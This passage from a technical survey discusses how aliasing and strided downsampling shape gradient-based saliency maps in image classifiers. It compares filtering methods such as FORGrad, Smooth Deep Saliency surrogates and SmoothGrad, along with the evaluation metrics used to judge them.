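| Standard | 93.63% | 11.73% | 0.00% |
| Standard, with blurred input | 90.80% | 29.66% | 0.03% |
| Anti-aliased throughout | 87.44% | 61.67% | 5.65% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.58% | 74.66% | 42.08% |

Anti-aliasing made the network much more resistant to weak attacks, but it gave little protection against stronger ones and reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 6 points. Besides changing the downsampling, the researchers blurred the signal around each ReLU and shifted the values so that at least 60% of each channel passed through. In ResNet-50, the blurs alone gave much less protection than the blurs and the shift together. The results therefore support reducing aliasing in general, but they do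 not show how much of the network's vulnerability to attacks came from the downsampling.

The perturbations are more direct evidence about the gradient, since the attacks use the gradient to compute them. Perturbations for the anti-aliased networks followed the edges in the photographs more closely than those for the standard networks. Grabinski and colleagues (2022) found a similar difference between networks they had trained on FGSM attacks. With standard downsampling, the perturbations contained high-frequency patterns, while with FLC pooling they affected the overall structure of the image.

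Training on FGSM attacks can fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist FGSM but not stronger attacks such as PGD. In the 2022 study, a PreAct-ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 was 0.16% accurate under PGD with standard downsampling, 1.33% with blur pooling and 38.41% with FLC pooling. This seems to show that completely removing aliasing prevents the failure and that blurring is not enough.

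Later results from the same group make that conclusion less certain. Grabinski and colleagues (2023) trained three networks of each type. The same architecture averaged 32.52% accuracy under PGD with standard downsampling and 33.15% with FLC pooling. A wider network with FLC pooling averaged 29.69%, with a standard deviation of 11.81 points, so at least one of the three had probably overfitted. Catastrophic overfitting therefore seems to depend heavily on the training settings and random seed, and the large gap in the 2022 study may overstate the effect of the downsampling.

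Removing aliasing also did little for robustness without adversarial training. With ε = 1, FLC pooling raised the PreAct-ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 7.15% to 10.00%. The researchers concluded that aliasing is only part of the problem. A gradient map without a grid is therefore not evidence that a network is robust.

A researcher can test whether the grid in a particular map marks a weakness by adding faint stripes with the same period to the test images and measuring how much the class scores change. If the stripes change the scores much more than lower-frequency waves of equal energy do, the network has a weakness at the stripes' frequency, even if the untrained network has the same grid.

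## Filtering the gradient and checking what is lost

A network retrained with new layers may learn something different, so retraining does not help someone who must explain an existing network. Filtering the existing network's gradient is a simpler correction, but a filter removes everything in a range of frequencies, whether it comes from the layers or the training data.

### The FORGrad filter

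FORGrad, the filter that Muzellec and colleagues proposed, takes the Fourier transform of the input gradient, discards all frequencies above a cut-off and transforms the rest back. For example, the row 3, 1, 3, 1 is the sum of a constant 2 and a part that alternates between 1 and −1. A low-pass filter like FORGrad removes the alternating part and leaves 2, 2, 2, 2, whether that part comes from a strided convolution or from a fine texture that the network learned to recognize.

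The researchers chose a separate cut-off for each combination of network and explanation method. They tried a range of values on 1,280 ImageNet images and kept the one with the highest average faithfulness score (insertion minus deletion). They then tested the filter on other images.

The best cut-off can be very low. On the researchers' scale, 224 means no filtering, and the best value in their example with gradient times input was 10. The unit is supposedly cycles per image, but an image 224 pixels wide has no frequency above 112 cycles, so the number may be the width of the part of the spectrum that the filter keeps. Either way, a cut-off of 10 keeps less than 1% of the Fourier coefficients, which removes most edges along with the fine grids. If the unit is cycles, the filter still keeps the coarsest grid of a network like VGG-16, which repeats only seven times across the image.

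The table gives the results for ResNet50. The fidelity score comes from a different test, which sets random groups of pixels to a baseline value and correlates the drop in the class score with each group's attribution. SquareGrad averages the squared gradients of noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad computes the variance of the gradients.

| Method | Faithfulness, original | Faithfulness, filtered | Fidelity, original | Fidelity, filtered |
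|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Filtering improved faithfulness for five of the seven methods and hardly changed fidelity. SquareGrad and VarGrad did not improve, but even without the filter they scored almost as high as filtered SmoothGrad. RISE, which needs no gradients, scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with about one second for the filtered gradient.

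The benefit was smaller on a vision transformer, possibly because a transformer downsamples only at the patch embedding. The plain gradient's score rose from 0.09 to 0.10, and SmoothGrad's from 0.11 to 0.17. On ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, the score for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07, so a cut-off chosen on one set of images can make the maps worse on another.

Filtering the gradient before computing the map worked better than filtering the finished map. For Integrated Gradients, the scores were 0.31 when the gradient was filtered and 0.26 when the map was filtered. One difference between the two is that Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input after the gradient is filtered, which puts the photograph's edges back into the map, so the map can look sharp even though the filtered gradient contains only broad shading.

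The filter left the results of the weight randomization test unchanged because smoothing a map does not make it depend on what the network learned.

### Correcting the strided layers

In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt and colleagues correct the gradient at the layers that cause the checkerboard pattern. They work with saliency maps of hidden layers, where the pattern from later strided convolutions can hide everything else.

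The simplest method, the backward hook, changes only the backward pass, so the network's predictions stay the same. At each strided convolution, it averages four copies of the gradient, each shifted by zero or one position along each axis. If the gradient repeats 1, 1 in one row and 1, −1 in the next, the average is 0.5 everywhere.

The bilinear surrogate replaces the strided convolutions in both the forward and the backward pass. Each replacement has a 3 × 3 convolution with a stride of 1, then bilinear downsampling, then another 3 × 3 convolution. The researchers trained each replacement to reproduce the output of the layer it replaced and left the other weights unchanged. They kept the first strided convolution because the gradient at a hidden layer never passes back through it.

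The table shows the results on ImageNet. Total variation measures the differences between neighbouring positions in a rescaled map. The reductions are for the plain gradient.

| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, surrogate | Less total variation, surrogate | Less total variation, backward hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 73.29% | 73.12% | 11.1% | 18.7% |
| ResNet50 | 76.15% | 76.05% | 8.2% | 13.2% |
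| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 57.89% | 57.86% | 14.1% | 18.7% |

The reductions were larger, 16.9% and 27.2%, for a ResNet18 that detects tumours in Camelyon16, a public set of lymph node scans. The original network's deeper maps had a strong checkerboard pattern. The surrogate's maps showed the outlines of cell nuclei in an early layer and whole nuclei in the next. For a network trained on the researchers' own tissue scans, the surrogate's maps highlighted individual nuclei in an early layer and structures made of many cells in later ones. These maps could help a pathologist see which cells a network relies on, but the researchers identified these structures only by eye, in example images.

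The surrogate's gradient could differ from the original network's even though their accuracies are nearly identical. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in photographs. The functions x₁ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 then give the same output for every photograph, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). The surrogate could similarly match the original on photographs while spreading its sensitivity over more pixels.

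### SmoothGrad as a filter

Averaging over noisy copies of an image also filters by frequency, but a different kind of frequency. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) analyses how quickly the output rises and falls as a pixel's brightness changes. Taking the derivative of a wave with frequency ω multiplies its amplitude by 2πω, so the gradient emphasizes rapid fluctuations. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ suppresses rapid fluctuations by multiplying the amplitude by exp(−2π²σ²ω²). SmoothGrad does both, so it responds most strongly to a middle band around ω = 1/(2πσ).

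Suppose the output depends on a pixel's brightness x, from 0 to 1, as

f(x) = sin(2πx) + 0.1 sin(40πx).

The second wave is only a tenth as high as the first, but its steepest slope is twice as large, so it dominates the plain gradient. Averaging with noise of σ = 0.01 reduces its steepest slope to about 0.9 times the first wave's. With σ = 0.05, the second wave practically disappears.

The noise level can therefore reverse the ranking of two pixels. If one pixel produces the slow wave and another the fast one, the fast pixel can rank higher with little noise and lower with more. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that maps which average squared gradients can contradict each other in this way, and propose averaging over many noise levels instead of choosing one.

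SmoothGrad does not blur neighbouring pixels together. If f = w(x₁ + x₃), the gradient is (w, 0, w, 0) at every noise level, so SmoothGrad leaves the stripes unchanged. This may be one reason FORGrad still improved SmoothGrad's score so much.

### Filtering in feature visualization

In feature visualization, filtering the gradient changes the path of the optimization. A common method divides each frequency component of the gradient by its frequency before updating the image. If waves of 8 and 80 cycles have equal amplitude in the gradient, the 8-cycle wave then grows ten times as fast.

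*Feature Visualization* describes this scaling as preconditioning. It keeps every component, so the scaled gradient is zero only where the original is zero. The optimization therefore has the same possible end points, though the scaling can affect which one it reaches. A filter with a hard cut-off, by contrast, prevents the image from ever gaining detail above the cut-off.

Filtering the gradient is also gentler than penalizing high frequencies in the image itself. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains that real edges can still form if the gradient keeps reinforcing them. But the gradient can also reinforce a grid from a strided convolution at every step. Scaling then delays the grid without preventing it, which is a reason to combine scaling with jitter.

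Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied the same scaling to features of Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. They compared the results by eye and judged those with scaling to be as good or better in nearly every case. Without a good starting image, the optimization collapsed into high-frequency noise. Blurring the gradient as well improved visualizations of the model's raw channels but harmed those of features from a sparse autoencoder.

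Filtering is less risky here than in a saliency map because the researcher can give the finished image to the unmodified network and measure the activation. In one such check, a feature that normally reached at most 3 to 4 rose to 10.6. However, a high activation does not make an image meaningful. A raw channel that normally ranged from 3 to 5 reached 14.3 on an image that mixed fragments of different animals.

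### Which maps the scores favour

FORGrad improved faithfulness mostly by raising insertion scores. Muzellec and colleagues repeated their test with random noise in place of removed pixels. For the plain gradient, filtering raised the insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but slightly worsened the deletion score, from 0.08 to 0.09. Deletion improved for only one of the seven methods. SmoothGrad's total gain shrank from 0.14 in the main test to 0.03, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on what replaces the missing pixels.

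Herdt and colleagues found a similar pattern with DeepLIFT maps of hidden layers on ImageNet. The surrogate's insertion scores were 2.1% better than the original network's, but its deletion scores were 11.8% worse. They suggest that the original network relies on fewer positions because its strided convolutions give some of them more weight. If so, the grid reflects real differences in the network's sensitivity, and smoothing it away hides them. The backward hook also made deletion scores 16.2% worse, even though it does not change the network's predictions.

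Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the scores are biased toward certain frequencies, using 1,000 random low-frequency maps and 1,000 random high-frequency maps. Each low-frequency map contained a smooth blob at a random position. The high-frequency maps contained the same values scattered over the image.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Faithfulness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
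| Gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Scattered values | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.310 |

Neither kind of random map contains any information about the network, yet the scattered maps have more than twice the fidelity of the blobs and about 80% of the gradient's. Fidelity therefore favours high frequencies, which may explain why it did not improve after filtering. The researchers saw no such bias in faithfulness, but the scattered maps also scored somewhat better on that metric because their deletion scores were lower.

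The blobs' advantage on insertion was only 0.008, so a general bias towards smooth maps cannot easily explain a gain of 0.10. But a blob at a random position often misses the object, whereas a blurred gradient may cover it. A blob at the centre of the image, where most objects are, would be a stricter control. If it scored as well as the filtered gradient, we could learn little about the network from the improvement.

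### Testing the removed frequencies

Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the removed frequencies help to predict the network's output. For a small change ε to an image x, the output is approximately f(x) + ε · g, where g is the gradient. They replaced g with a filtered gradient g_σ and measured the error

ζ(x, σ) = |f(x + ε) − (f(x) + ε · g_σ)|.

The error stayed close to that of the full gradient even at the lowest cut-off, 5. It was larger when the researchers replaced the gradient with zeros, a shuffled copy of its values or random noise. On ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the errors for zeros and shuffled values were about ten times that of the most heavily filtered gradient. They concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative and can be treated as noise.

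A random perturbation is almost perpendicular to the gradient, but this cannot fully explain the result. A colour image 224 pixels wide contains 150,528 values, so the cosine between the gradient and independent random noise is typically about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026. The term ε · g is then very small for a perturbation of that size, and the error may come almost entirely from the network's curvature. If so, removing part or even all of the gradient would hardly matter, but the control with zeros had a much larger error.

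The same control raises another problem, because a heavily filtered gradient could do much better than zeros only if the removed frequencies had little energy. That is hard to reconcile with the high-frequency content that the researchers measured in the gradients. If ε is independent noise with standard deviation s, removing a part h of the gradient adds an error with standard deviation s‖h‖. If h contains 80% of the gradient's energy, this is about 89% of the error from removing the whole gradient.

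Smooth perturbations would resolve the contradiction but make the test much weaker. In the earlier example, the full gradient is (3, 1, 3, 1) and the filtered one is (2, 2, 2, 2). If every pixel brightens by 1, both predict a change of 8. If the pixels change by (1, −1, 1, −1), the full gradient predicts 4 and the filtered one predicts 0. Muzellec and colleagues do not state how they chose ε, so the experiment does not show that the removed frequencies are uninformative.

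A more direct test would change the image along the removed part of the gradient and, separately, along the part that remains, using changes of equal size. If only the change along the remaining part noticeably affected the class score, the filter would have lost little. The test should use several sizes, because a very small change only confirms what the gradient already shows.

Other evidence suggests that networks use some of what filters remove. Adversarial perturbations often contain high-frequency patterns. Herdt and colleagues also tried averaging over shifts in the forward pass, so that the smoother gradient would be the network's own gradient. ResNet34's accuracy fell from 73.29% to 53.25%, and ResNet50's fell from 76.15% to 73.00%. The trained surrogate kept its accuracy, so some of this loss may have come from giving later layers unfamiliar activations.

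*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports a filter learned to make a model's errors agree as closely as possible with people's. The filter kept mostly low frequencies. Removing high frequencies brought the model's errors closer to people's, so they must affect its predictions.

### The explanation gap

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* argues that a smoothed map explains a smoother function than the original network. This is exactly true for SmoothGrad, because averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the input gives the gradient of the average output over those copies. This averaged function may behave differently from the network.

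The paper defines the explanation gap between a network f and the smoother function f̃ as

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx,

where the integral covers the data. Because f̃ is usually unknown, the researchers measure a substitute, the absolute difference between the expected frequencies of the plain gradient and the smoothed map. For example, if the gradient has an expected frequency of 19 cycles and the smoothed map has one of 10, the measured gap is 9.

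The table gives this measured gap in the paper's scaled units. The first two columns are for small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with softplus. The other two are for networks trained on ImageNet. Values are not directly comparable across datasets.

| Method | Small network, ReLU | Small network, softplus | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
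| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

Grad-CAM has the largest gap on ResNet50, where it lowers the expected frequency from 0.263 to 0.133, partly because its maps are coarse. SmoothGrad's gap falls from 0.104 to 0.005 when the small network uses softplus, because that network's gradient is already smooth and leaves little for SmoothGrad to remove. The researchers see this as an argument for training smoother networks instead of smoothing their maps afterwards. This does not help with an existing ReLU network, and the softplus networks were less accurate after longer training.

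Two maps can have a measured gap of zero and still differ. For example, moving all the bright regions of a map from a dog to the grass could leave its expected frequency unchanged. Guided backpropagation's gap of 0.000 on the softplus network therefore shows only that its maps have the same expected frequency as the gradient.

A large gap does not prove that a method has removed learned structure, because the plain gradient used as the reference includes any architectural grid. Even a perfect correction, one that removed only the grid, would have a gap. The gap measures how far a map has moved from the network's actual sensitivity, and a grid is part of that sensitivity even when training did not cause it.

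### When to filter

For small image changes that contain only the frequencies kept by a low-pass filter, the filtered gradient predicts the same change in output as the full gradient, because the removed part is perpendicular to every such change. Filtering is therefore suitable for finding which broad regions affect a score, such as whether a classifier responds more to a dog or to the grass around it. It is also useful in feature visualization, where the researcher can check the result on the original network.

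The unfiltered gradient is better for studying adversarial weaknesses, sensitivity to individual pixels or the effects of downsampling. It is also safer when the learned feature may be small. If a classifier detects a disease from specks three pixels wide, a filter that blurs everything narrower than 11 pixels could spread the response over healthy tissue, and responses of opposite sign could cancel.

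Reporting both maps lets a reader see whether a conclusion depends on the filter. If the gradient is concentrated on the dog only after filtering, any claim about the dog applies only to broad changes in the image, not to the network's sensitivity as a whole. The researcher should also report the cut-off, how they chose it and what share of the gradient's energy the filter removed. It also helps to show the removed part as a third map. Averaging its squared values over many photographs can reveal a fixed grid. If the third map's bright regions follow the same kind of object across photographs, and an untrained network's do not, the filter has probably removed something the network learned.
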